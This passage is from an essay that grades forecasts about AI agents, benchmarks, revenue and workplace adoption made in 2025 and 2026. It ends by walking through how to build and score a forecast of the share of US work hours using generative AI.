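Companies reported scattered gains. According to Kell's *2025 was the year of agentic AI. How did we do?* (2025), Capital One credits an agent for car dealers with turning 55% more enquiries into sales, and PepsiCo credits agents with faster software testing. The property firm JLL had 34 agents, all still "in discovery and development". Salesforce had closed 18,000 deals for its agent platform since October 2024, but when it put an agent on its own support site, customers asked questions the agent couldn't answer.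 Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, still said agents had let him cut his support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000, according to City AM's *2025 was set to be the year of AI agents*. In a Deloitte survey that Kell cites, only 11% of organisations were using agents in production.

### Grading the sentence in parts

Because the prediction says "may," no outcome could prove it wrong. A reader can supply a probability, but one outcome cannot show whether 30% or 60% was the better number. The word "and" makes the prediction harder to fulfill, because both events have to happen. Someone who gave agents a 60% chance of joining the workforce, and a 40% chance of materially changing output if they did, should have given the two together a 24% chance.

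"The first AI agents" is an easy condition, since a few agents at a few firms are enough to meet it.

"Join the workforce" is a metaphor, and Altman himself put it in quotation marks. On a modest reading, it means agents regularly do multi-step paid work that a person would otherwise have done. Coding agents and some customer service agents did this in 2025. On a more ambitious reading, it means a manager can give an agent a project as they would a new colleague. No agent could do that by December. On the Remote Labor Index, the test built from real freelance projects, the best agent in 2025 produced acceptable work 2.5% of the time.

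A reasonable threshold for "materially change the output of companies" is that a company produced at least 10% more because of agents, or the same amount with at least 10% less labour. Salesforce's support department passes easily if Benioff's account is right, but he sells the agents in question, and a department is only part of a company. OpenAI, which sells Codex, used it to build the Android version of its video app Sora in 28 days, according to AI with Allie's *The Entire 2025 AI Year in Review*. A few small software firms probably passed as well, since their output is mostly code. Companies in general clearly did not. Yotzov and colleagues found that around the turn of 2026, most executives still saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity.

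| Part of the sentence | Reading | Grade at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| "may" | Any chance above zero | Cannot be graded |
| "the first AI agents" | A few agents at a few firms | Met |
| "join the workforce" | Regularly do paid work of several steps | Met in programming, partly in customer service |
| "join the workforce" | Take on projects as an employee would | Not met |
| "materially change the output of companies" | At least 10%, at a few companies | Probably met, mostly on sellers' evidence |
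| "materially change the output of companies" | At least 10%, at companies in general | Not met |

Weil's March forecast was right, or very close to it. In September 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal standard at the International Collegiate Programming Contest, which puts them ahead of nearly all human programmers at that kind of problem. Agents could sometimes fill out a form or book a table, so his forecast about those tasks was right only if "able to" means succeeding some of the time. Someone who has to watch the agent for 14 minutes gains little by not booking the table themselves. Amodei's forecast was partly right. By OpenAI's count, GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, matched or beat experienced professionals in about 71% of comparisons on the GDPval test, but the instructions were far more complete than those a new graduate usually gets.

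### Newport's case and the case against it

Newport says of the predictions by Altman, Weil and Benioff that "none of that ended up happening". No product did for other office work what Claude Code did for programming, and the general agents that companies released could not take over major parts of anyone's job. Newport is right if Altman meant agents that accept assignments as human staff do, which is how Newport reads him.

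But Newport gets the dates of Claude Code and Codex wrong. He writes that they had become impressive "in previous years", and so treats them as a reason for the optimism of January 2025. Both products came out during 2025, so they should count among that year's results, which makes it hard to maintain that nothing happened.

The best case for Altman rests on those two products. His prediction concerned only the first agents, and those did arrive, in the occupation where people most expected them. Companies paid for them at a rate that surprised even people who build such tools. Willison began the year predicting that agents would not happen and ended it by marking himself "half right". An assistant that does anything a user asks had not appeared, but systems that do useful work by running tools over many steps had, and he found them "extraordinarily useful".

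Altman's prediction narrowly came true if read literally. But most readers pictured a digital colleague, as his metaphor suggested, and that did not arrive.

### Why the scorecards disagree

Several websites keep public records of AI predictions, and they grade this one differently. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists it as "Missed" under the heading "AI agents join the workforce in 2025", which leaves out the prediction's "may" and "first" and its claim about output. Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026) focuses on the second half of the prediction, calls "materially change output" oversold, and gives it four points out of ten.

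Press reports had already strengthened the wording. NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* said that agents "will" join the workforce, a few lines above the quotation in which Altman said they "may". City AM wrote that he had predicted agents would "completely upturn the workplace". Outlook Business turned Weil's claim about coding contests into a headline about surpassing human coders. Anyone who grades from these reports will be grading a bolder forecast than the speaker made.

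In June, Altman's own review of the year in *The Gentle Singularity* addressed yet another claim, that 2025 had "seen the arrival of agents that can do real cognitive work". This claim is about capability, and it was defensible by then. He also wrote that AI could greatly increase the output of the people who use it, but he did not return to the output of companies.

A scorekeeper can also quote a prediction about one stage and grade it on another. AI Forecast Ledger records Geoffrey Hinton's forecast as deep learning outperforming radiologists within five years, which is about capability, but grades it by whether the number of radiologists fell. The grade of "missed" is fair for his advice to stop training radiologists, but it isn't evidence about how well the software reads scans.

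None of this makes scorecards useless. A reader just has to look at the claim in the entry before looking at the mark.

### Wrong or early

Intelligibberish adds that the prediction "wasn't wrong—it was early". Its evidence in March 2026 was itself a forecast, made by Gartner, about agents in enterprise applications.

An early forecast scores the same as a wrong one, because both missed the deadline. The distinction still matters for what to expect next, because a forecaster who was early understood something that one who was wrong did not. A missed forecast should count as early only if the event happened soon after the deadline, in the form the forecaster described, and for roughly the reason the forecaster gave. Without a limit on the delay, any missed forecast could be defended as early. Karpathy worked at OpenAI on an agent that used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages, long before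 language models were good enough to support one. In Patel's interview with him, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he calls that project "way too early", and it was a misstep at the time regardless of what came later.

In software, the ambitious reading of Altman's sentence was early by a few weeks to a year. Karpathy wrote in February 2026 that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (reproduced in Willison 2026). Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, puts the turning point a month earlier, when Anthropic released Opus 4.5. If either date is right, companies had only weeks to change their output before Altman's deadline, and those weeks included December, when few companies can change anything.

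Agents were soon writing large programs. Early in 2026, the company Cursor had a group of agents build a web browser from scratch, and they wrote more than a million lines of code in about a week. Willison had expected a browser built mostly by AI to arrive about three years later. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. Porting its roughly 535,000 lines of code took 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of new code in about three and a half months, according to Engineer's Codex in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (November 2026). One engineer directed most of the work, with a team's support, and estimated that the AI bill was about $120,000. The engineer also estimated that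 a whole team would once have needed a year or two, so the project was between three and seven times as fast in calendar time.

These are material changes in what a company can produce, but rewrites are close to an ideal task for an agent. The old program shows what the new one has to do, and its tests catch most of the mistakes. Willison makes the same point about browsers, which have public test suites. Customers also get much the same product, though perhaps a faster one. Engineers are more likely to write about a rewrite that worked than about one they abandoned.

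Outside software, the cases are less concrete. In administration, Bill McDermott, who runs the business software company ServiceNow, said at Davos in January 2026 that he was using agents to automate his IT department and had moved the staff to other work instead of laying them off, according to OODA Loop. In law, the clearest case is OpenAI's own legal team, which switched most of its AI use to Codex in the spring. Neither case includes a count of finished work, such as contracts reviewed per lawyer, to compare with Sumner's 535,000 lines. A good case in finance would be a company that closes its monthly books in two days instead of six, with the same staff and no increase in later corrections. Reconciling a ledger is similar to a software rewrite because the result can be checked independently, in this case against the bank statement. Advice on whether to settle a lawsuit has no such check,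 so success at reconciling ledgers is weak evidence that agents can give good legal advice.

AI has made progress in general office work. Newport himself wrote in 2026 that AI was "undeniably starting to impact the knowledge sector", though in ways "both weirder and less dire" than people had predicted. But in Epoch AI's November 2026 trial, even the leading models fell short of an employee's standard. It is too soon to call Altman's prediction merely early for this kind of work, because what he predicted has not yet happened.

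In January 2026, OODA Loop carried a Davos report announcing that 2026 would "actually be the year of agentic AI", a label previously given to 2025. Someone who makes this prediction every year will probably be right eventually, so one correct prediction would not be evidence of foresight.

### What a year's delay costs

Suppose the owner of the wholesale company had read Altman's sentence in January 2025, as a clerk was leaving. Replacing the clerk would cost $60,000 a year for 1,800 hours of work. If an agent could do the job, licences and checking its work would cost $10,000. If it couldn't, the owner would have to hire temporary staff at $50 an hour, or $90,000 for the year.

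Leaving the post empty saves $50,000 if the agent works and loses $30,000 if it doesn't. The bet pays on average only if the probability *p* that the agent works satisfies

50,000*p* > 30,000(1 − *p*),

which means that *p* must be above 37.5%. The owner therefore needed to know whether "may" meant 20% or 60%, and Altman's sentence could not tell them. In the event the agent would not have been ready, and the owner would have lost $30,000, or $60,000 if the delay had lasted two years. Even an agent that worked on the first day would have needed months of checking before it saved any time, so the true threshold was higher. A temporary contract for the new clerk might have cost slightly more per hour and avoided most of the risk.

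Investors lose from delay even when the money eventually arrives. A $1 million investment that pays back $1.3 million earns 30% if the money comes after one year, but only 14% a year if it comes after two. A start-up with 12 months of cash may run out before the money arrives. Kell reports that Salesforce's shares were under pressure in late 2025 even though its sales of agents were rising, because investors had hoped firms would adopt agents faster.

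Acting on the opposite belief could also waste time and money. After the failures of 2025, a software company might have decided that agents were years away and begun a two-year rewrite by hand in January 2026. It would have been less than a third of the way through when Sumner published his account of a rewrite that took 11 days.

### The sceptics, by the same rule

The psychologist Gary Marcus published 25 predictions for 2025 on New Year's Day and sorted them by confidence, which neither Altman nor Weil did (Marcus, in *Review of past predictions*). With high confidence, he expected agents to be "endlessly hyped" but "far from reliable, except possibly in very narrow use cases". He was right about web errands but only partly right about coding. The exception makes his prediction harder to prove wrong, much as "may" does for Altman's. Programming is hardly a very narrow use, and a sceptic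 who calls it one should not object if an optimist says that coding agents have joined the workforce.

Marcus also predicted, with high confidence, that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce, and probably less than 5%. This was correct but very safe, since Altman's forecast was compatible with it and almost nobody expected one worker in ten to lose their job to AI within a year. Marcus's medium-confidence forecast that companies would move agents and other AI into full production only tentatively was bolder, and the surveys support it. He also thought 2025 "could well be" the year when valuations of the big AI companies started to fall. They had not done so by the end of the year, when he wrote that they might "go up before they fall". Under the rule applied to Altman, this forecast gets no grade, because no outcome could prove "could well be" wrong.

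By his own count, Marcus got 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions right. The count is believable, but many of the predictions were that things such as lawsuits, hallucinations and light regulation would continue, as most things do over a single year. One of the more useful predictions was that no AI system would solve more than four of the tasks on a list he had agreed with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. That prediction was specific enough to be publicly proven wrong, and it turned out to be correct.

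Karpathy's "decade of agents" claim, made in October 2025 when most of the year's evidence was in, covered both the present and the future. He told Patel that an agent should be like an employee or an intern, and that companies did not use agents that way because "they just don't work". By that definition he was right about 2025. Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, said he had accepted 2025 as the year of agents the day before. He saw no conflict because he meant coding tools, while Karpathy meant substitutes for staff.

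Karpathy forecast that the remaining problems would take about ten years to solve, so nobody can grade the forecast until 2035. He based the number on his sense that the problems seemed solvable but hard: "it just feels like a decade to me". Within three months he was writing most of his code by giving agents instructions in English, and he thought they had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December, as The Decoder reported. Some of the obstacles he had listed have also shrunk. He said agents could not use a computer properly, but by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra could operate one through its screen. He also said agents could not learn on the job, because a user could not tell them something once and expect them to remember it. Astra can search its notes from earlier work, which helps, but a clerk at the wholesaler would be expected to remember a customer's habits without looking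 them up every morning.

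## Which forecasters have been accurate

Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the website AI Digest about the state of AI at the end of the year. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, was 40%, and the actual best score was 40.7%. But they underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which they expected to be $16 billion by December and was actually $30.4 billion.

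The same people made both forecasts, so a single overall score would not be very informative. Forecasters' records on AI are easier to interpret when compared on one type of question at a time.

### Benchmark scores

AI Digest recruited survey respondents mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, so they followed AI closely. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, according to Epoch AI, which analysed the results. Despite their enthusiasm, they clearly overestimated the next year's models on only one of the survey's five benchmarks.

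| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems; a human expert scores 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

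The largest error was on Cybench. Some respondents thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores there, because a model that wins hacking contests might also help criminals. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later.

Forecasts made further ahead were much too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers a 2022 tournament of 169 superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI and climate change. Superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that AI went on to make on four tests, and experts gave 24.6%. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% probability to AI reaching gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and experts gave 8.6%.

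Murphy and colleagues report that in 2025 the median expert on LEAP, the Institute's panel, expected a FrontierMath score of 75% by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Models reached 94% by September 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own as a LEAP panellist. He had predicted 32% by the end of 2026, more than most of the panel expected, and models passed that figure a year early.

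Hardly anyone foresaw how quickly AI would solve open problems in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers were asked when AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Their median answer was about 2054. The median LEAP expert put the chance of AI solving one, or helping substantially, at 10% by 2027 and 20% by 2030. Todd said 7% by the end of 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, found by its AI agents, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). This result alone would not show that the LEAP experts were badly calibrated, but their other forecasts about mathematics were also too low.

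Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often picked a figure halfway between the fast trend and the older, slower one, but the fast trend continued. He also misjudged how scores rise. Going from 2% to 4% adds only two points but roughly doubles the odds, and the same doubling takes a score from 10% to about 18%, or from 40% to about 57%.

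Ajeya Cotra, who came third of the 421 in the AI Digest survey, made a similar mistake the next year. In January 2026, she forecast that the best 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would be 24 hours by December, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. In March, she wrote that 24 hours already looked much too low and guessed over 100. In METR's November results, the best models reached about a working week, or roughly 40 hours. METR had changed its set of tasks by then, so the comparison is rough, but her January forecast seems to have been too low and her correction too high.

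### Revenue

The AI Digest respondents underestimated revenue partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure. It listed the three companies' combined annualised revenue as $4.7 billion, but the OpenAI part of that sum dated from August 2024, and the total had reached about $6.4 billion by the end of the year. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the listed figure. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, so the old baseline accounts for about $6 billion of the $14 billion error. The rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose nearly fivefold over the year.

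Many later forecasts were still too low, even though the forecasters had seen what happened in 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI becomes superintelligent within three years, predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Todd may be an exception, because his median forecast for the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which he now thinks could be too high.

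### Hours of use, and what the panel was shown

LEAP's panellists also forecast the share of American work hours in which people would use generative AI. The median expert forecast was 4% for 2025, 8% for 2027 and 18% for 2030, according to the launch text reproduced in Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?* Todd puts the actual figure at 5.7% for the end of 2025, so the panel appears to have underestimated how fast AI would spread at work.

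This conclusion depends on the baseline. Panellists saw the old figure of 2% when they answered, not the corrected 4.1% that Murphy and colleagues used later. The experts who answered 4% were therefore predicting that use would double, although their forecast was slightly below the corrected baseline.

With the corrected baseline, the panellists would have forecast about 8% if they were thinking in multiples, which is far too high, or about 6% if they were thinking in percentage points, which is close. A forecaster who predicted no change from the corrected baseline would have been wrong by 1.6 points, compared with 1.7 for the panel. The panel forecast too low a level, but this is poor evidence that experts underrated growth.

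The outcome is uncertain too. AI CERTs, a company that sells AI training, dates the 5.7% figure to August 2025, some months before the forecast's deadline. Since then the share has been as high as 6.3% and, in August 2026, as low as 5.3%, according to Harvard University's tracker. All of these figures are above 4%, so it is fairly safe to say that the forecast was too low, but not by how much.

A baseline that was correct when a panel saw it can later be revised. The 2024 adoption figures were revised upward after the order of the survey's questions changed, according to a notice on the web page for the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025). A forecast based on the old figures would now look less accurate.

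The panel's forecast of 8% for 2027 could still prove too high. The share rose by only about 1.2 points between November 2024 and August 2026, and it would need to rise by 2.7 points in the next 16 months to reach 8%. Todd's forecast of 12% would require the share to more than double.

Firms have predicted their own AI adoption reasonably well. The U.S. Census Bureau asks them whether they expect to use AI in the next six months, and between December 2025 and May 2026 the share saying yes ranged from 20% to 23%. So in December at least 20% expected to use AI within six months, and 19.8% were using it in early May, about six weeks before that period ended. In May at most 23% expected to use it within six months, and 25.0% were using it by the start of November.

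Firms' plans overestimated AI use by a fraction of a point in one case and underestimated it by at least two points in the other. Both times, they were more accurate than assuming that use would stay the same. But two overlapping half-years are a short record, and each firm reported only its own plans. The total can match the plans even if some firms that intended to start using AI never did and others started unexpectedly. The plans also don't cover how much work firms will do with AI, which is where forecasters most need help.

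### Output and jobs

Most forecasters expected AI to have had little effect on national output and employment by now, and Todd says they were right. In early 2025, he wrote that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while".

Firms' own reports are consistent with this. In *AI and Employment*, Tabarrok (2026) compares two rounds of a Census Bureau question about how AI had affected each firm's headcount over six months. In the winter of 2023–24, 94.6% of firms reported no change. Two years later, when far more firms used AI, 95.7% reported no change, 2.3% reported an increase and 2.0% a decrease. Most of these firms didn't use AI. If all the reported changes came from firms that did, about a quarter of AI users reported one. Changes would then be much more common among users than the overall figure suggests, though the gains and losses would still roughly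 cancel out.

Forecasters who correctly predicted no visible effect on national output and employment deserve only modest credit, because these rarely move far from trend in two years. An effect of half a point would also be nearly impossible to see, as the arithmetic of hours and productivity showed, so the forecasts could have seemed right even if AI had begun to affect the economy.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of 69 economists, which ended in February 2026, the average economist gave a 47% chance to moderate AI progress by 2030 and 14% to rapid progress. Yet the economists expected growth of about 2.5% a year, slightly above the roughly 2% in most official forecasts. To explain this, they cited the slow spread of earlier technologies, an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

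This combination of strong AI and near-normal growth is still untested. One part of the moderate scenario has arrived early. The scenario included AI that could complete five-day coding tasks, and in METR's latest results the best models come close to that at a 50% success rate. Other parts, such as robots that can find their way around any home, have not arrived. Growth data may never settle the question, because the difference between 2% and 2.5% is smaller than the usual variation from year to year.

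The economists' forecast for the rapid scenario will be easier to test if that scenario happens. They expected growth of 3.5% a year even if AI outperforms every software engineer and can run a company as well as a highly competent chief executive. If growth were 8% instead, they would have greatly underestimated AI's effect, and if it were 2%, they would have overestimated it.

LEAP has a similar unresolved forecast about white-collar jobs. Its median expert expected employment in these jobs to grow by 2% between January 2025 and December 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued. A quarter of the experts expected it to fall by 4% or more. LEAP did not ask the experts how much of the slowdown AI would cause, so even if the median forecast proves exactly right, that would not show that they understood AI's part in it.

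### Company leaders

Todd found that the leaders of AI companies were the main group that was too optimistic, and only slightly. When they predict something will happen in six months, he suggests expecting it in six to 18 months.

Dario Amodei's forecast about code is a good test of Todd's rule. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. AI Forecast Ledger marks the forecast as missed, and across the software industry it plainly was. Under the rule, it should have come true by about September 2026. By then AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories, but even Google, which had reason to quote a high number, said AI wrote 75% of its new code in 2026. Nobody measures the share for all the code in the world, so the rule works here only if Amodei meant companies like his own.

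Amodei's better-known warning, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, runs to 2030, so nobody can judge it yet. The 19% gap in young workers' employment between occupations more and less exposed to AI points in the direction he warned of, but it is well short of half, and AI probably explains only part of it.

AI company leaders have an advantage over other forecasters in predicting what models will be able to do, because they have often seen early versions of those models. They know less about how other companies work, and their predictions about how AI will change that work have been less accurate. Sam Altman's prediction about agents in 2025 is an example.

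### A scenario and an annual report

Most scenarios are too vague to grade, but *AI 2027* gave figures and dates. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their own scenario with events and concluded that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026, they raised the estimate to about 75% as more data came in. A change the scenario placed 12 months ahead would take about 18 months at 65% of the predicted pace and 16 months at 75%.

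The scenario's largest errors were predictions of too much too soon. It predicted that the best score on SWE-Bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the score reached only 74.5%. It also predicted that the leading company's valuation would reach $500 billion in June 2025, and OpenAI got there in October. Its revenue forecast for OpenAI at the end of 2025 was $18 billion, slightly below the actual figure of about $20 billion.

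The 65% also depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo combined the results. They averaged within each category of prediction first, so that a category with many predictions would not dominate. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The time horizon has two grades because the graph they originally published contained an error. Progress ran at 66% of the pace shown in that graph, but at 104% of the pace their model should have produced. They disclosed all of this, which is more than most forecasters do, but a less candid author could have reported only the most favorable figure.

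The scenario predicted that in mid-2025 personal assistants would struggle to find many users, while specialised coding agents would begin to change programming out of public view. That is close to what happened, and closer than Altman's prediction for the same year.

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has the longest record. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, which the report grades a year later. Of the 69 graded since 2018, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. The success rate is 48% if partial results count for nothing, 57% if they count for half and 67% if they count in full.

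Many of the predictions were for unlikely events, such as a particular merger collapsing, so a success rate near 50% is a good result. To know how good, we would need the probability that an informed outsider would have given each event beforehand, and the authors don't publish probabilities.

The authors scored 75% on products, adoption and company behaviour in their analysis of the predictions up to 2024, with half credit for partial results, but only 38% each on investment and geopolitics. Those two categories had only four predictions each, so turning one miss into a hit would have raised either score to 63%. The authors say most of their misses were errors of timing. In 2018, for example, they predicted that access to Asian chip makers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the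 centre of American export controls.

### Superforecasters, simple rules and bots

Superforecasters earned their name mostly on geopolitical questions, and so far they have not been better than experts at forecasting AI. Of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament, 38 now have answers, and the two groups were about equally accurate across those 38. On the AI questions, the superforecasters were further off than the experts because they expected less progress.

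Individual forecasters in both groups did not beat the simple rules of assuming that nothing will change or extending the current trend. These rules do well partly because many questions concern unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. The tournament's median forecasts were much more accurate than the typical individual's. There is weak evidence that they beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule.

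Collective forecasts have a good record across many subjects. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a study of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms, in which events generally happened about as often as the forecasts implied. However, the researchers found systematic bias in some highly consequential areas, so collective forecasts may not be as reliable on questions about AI.

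*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots. The bots trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. By the summer of 2026 they trailed by 0.26, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie. A team of all 274 bots trailed by 12 points, so adding forecasters to an average helps only if they are accurate enough.

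These contests mostly use ordinary questions with a clear answer. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers still need to learn how well bots do on other kinds, such as questions about what would follow if some event took place. Many questions about agents are of this kind, such as what will happen to a firm's costs if it gives its accountants an agent. Success at forecasting elections is weak evidence of skill at answering them.

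### Do people underrate AI and overrate its effect on work?

A popular summary of these records is that people underestimate AI's future capabilities and overestimate how much it will change work. Epoch AI quotes a related observation by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, that models become impressive as fast as optimists predict but useful only as fast as sceptics predict.

Experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress on most benchmarks, while Sam Altman and Geoffrey Hinton, in his advice about radiologists, expected workplaces to change too soon. The AI Digest respondents also overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and about 0.6% did. Some of the respondents with the highest forecasts had expected AI to disrupt the job market.

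Revenue is evidence against the summary, because customers were spending far more on AI than almost anyone had predicted. Spending doesn't prove that AI has changed the work, and a few heavy users can account for much of the total. But firms would be unlikely to keep multiplying their spending on something they found useless. Work hours are also evidence against the summary, though weaker once the baseline is corrected.

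There is also a problem with who "people" are. The table sorts the errors by group.

| | Capability | Revenue | Use at work | Output and jobs so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest respondents | Mostly close | Far too low | | |
| Expert panels and superforecasters | Too low, superforecasters most of all | Too low | Too low, from an old baseline | About right |
| *AI 2027* | Somewhat too high | Too low | | |
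| Leaders of AI companies | Somewhat too high | | Too high | Too high |

The panels underrated AI capability and company leaders overrated change at work, but no group in the table did both. The summary therefore combines the errors of different groups. A reader who applies it to a panel might raise the panel's benchmark forecast and lower its forecast for work hours, but panels have not yet been shown to need the second correction. Chief executives' forecasts of change at work do need to be lowered, and their forecasts of model capability need to be lowered slightly.

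### How much these records can bear

A forecaster's score depends on which forecasts are counted. AI Forecast Ledger logs what it calls the "loudest" public predictions, and one of the five it has settled came true. Loud predictions are usually bold, so a low score is unsurprising and is weak evidence about the quieter forecasts the same people made. Five is also a small sample. If each prediction had an even chance of coming true, one or none would do so about 19% of the time. A forecaster can score well by predicting that familiar things will continue, as Gary Marcus often did for 2025.

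Forecasters who grade themselves can be lenient without meaning to be. The State of AI Report marked five of its ten predictions for the latest year as partly right, compared with eight of the previous 59. It may have had an unusual number of near misses, and it publishes a reason for each mark, so readers can check. Todd also graded his own forecasts, though he was hard on himself.

Questions about AI are less independent than they look. One strong new model can raise the scores on mathematics, programming and computer use in the same week, so a forecaster who misjudged that model will be wrong on all of them. If *n* questions have errors with a correlation of *r*, they carry about as much information about a forecaster's bias as

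*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent questions. With five benchmarks and a correlation of 0.7, which is an assumption for illustration, that comes to 1.3. The AI Digest respondents' good results on benchmarks are therefore closer to one success than to five.

Todd's comparison also covers only 18 months, during which AI progress was unusually fast. Anyone who habitually expects fast progress would look accurate over that period. If progress had slowed in 2025, the superforecasters might now have the best record, using the same methods.

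Accuracy over a year or two may also be a poor guide to longer forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, the Institute found no correlation between how well people did on the questions resolved so far and what they believed about AI and other risks over the rest of the century. The people whose FrontierMath forecasts were closest could still be wrong about office work in 2030.

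## Making and scoring a forecast for the year ahead

Once a question is checkable, a forecaster still needs a number to answer it with and, later, a way to tell whether the number was any good. The work takes seven steps:

1. Write down the question and the rule for settling it.
2. Find the newest value and the date it refers to.
3. Extend the past readings into the future in several ways.
4. Adjust the results for base rates and for changes already under way.
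5. Write down a median and an interval.
6. Write down what evidence would change them.
7. Score the forecast when the answer arrives.

The median is the figure that the result is equally likely to fall above or below. An 80% interval should contain the result four times out of five, with a 10% chance that the result falls below it and a 10% chance that it falls above.

The share of American work hours in which people use generative AI is a good example of something to forecast. The forecaster predicts the share that the Real-Time Population Survey will publish for November 2027, its last round of that year. If the survey has stopped by then, a judge named in advance picks the most similar survey to replace it.

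### Extending the readings

The share was 4.1% in November 2024 and, by Todd's account, 5.7% at the end of 2025, a rise of 1.6 percentage points in about a year. A straight line adds 1.6 points in each of the next two years and reaches 8.9% at the end of 2027. On a logistic curve, the odds grow by a constant factor each year. They rose from 0.043 to 0.060, a factor of 1.41, and two more years of that growth bring the share to 10.8%.

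The date of a figure matters as much as its value. If the 5.7% actually dates from August 2025, the rise took nine months, and the same calculations give 10.5% and 14.6%.

Newer readings are lower. The share was 6.3% in May 2026, according to the FRED Blog, and 5.3% in August, according to Harvard University's tracker.

| Readings used | Straight line, November 2027 | Logistic curve, November 2027 |
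|---|---|---|
| November 2024 and end of 2025 | 8.9% | 10.8% |
| November 2024 and May 2026 | 8.5% | 9.6% |
| November 2024 and August 2026 | 6.2% | 6.4% |
| Best fit to all four | 7.2% | 7.6% |
| August 2026, with no further change | 5.3% | 5.3% |

The choice of readings affects the answer more than the choice of formula. The best fit is also the least sensitive to a wrong date. Moving the 5.7% reading back to August 2025 lowers its two results by less than 0.2 points.

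### How far to trust the August reading

It is better to work out how much weight the August figure deserves than to accept it fully, which gives a forecast of about 6%, or to ignore it, which gives about 9%.

Suppose a tenth of workers use AI for half their hours and nobody else uses it. The share is then 5%, and the standard deviation across workers is 15 points. In a survey of 3,500 workers, the standard error is 15/√3,500, or about 0.25 points. Changes in who answers the survey add to that, so 0.4 is a reasonable guess for the total error. The trend up to May pointed to 6.7% in August, and that estimate might have an error of 0.3. The weight on the new reading should be

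0.3²/(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.36.

The August reading was 1.4 points below the trend, so the best estimate of the true share is 6.7 − 0.36 × 1.4, or 6.2%. Both error sizes are guesses, and someone who trusts the survey more would get an estimate closer to 5.3%.

Other evidence suggests that the fall in August was partly a fluke. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues surveyed 38,375 adults in the summer of 2026 and found that 45% of workers used AI for work at least once a month (*AI and Time at Work*, 2026). Their question covered all AI, so the comparison is loose, but 45% is closer to the share who used generative AI for their jobs in May (45.2%) than in August (40.5%). The share of work hours that people said AI had saved them fell only slightly, from 2.2% in the second quarter to 2.1% in August.

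Hours of use can fall while AI does more. The wholesaler's accountant spent 6.3% of her working time on the reconciliation when she rechecked every line, and 2.5% once she checked only a sample. She was relying on AI more, but the survey would have recorded less use. Nobody knows how common this is. Because the question is about the published share, a forecaster who expects more unattended agents has some reason to lower the forecast.

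### A median and an interval

The share would rise from 6.2% in August 2026 to 7.4% by November 2027 if it grew at the pace of the fitted line, and to 8.0% if it grew at the faster pace seen between November 2024 and May 2026.

The base rates are mixed. The share is still low, so its growth could speed up if adoption follows an S-shaped curve. But growth in the number of users has slowed, and generative AI is the only one of the five earlier cases in which the share, based on a comparable count of users, rose by more than ten percentage points in a year.

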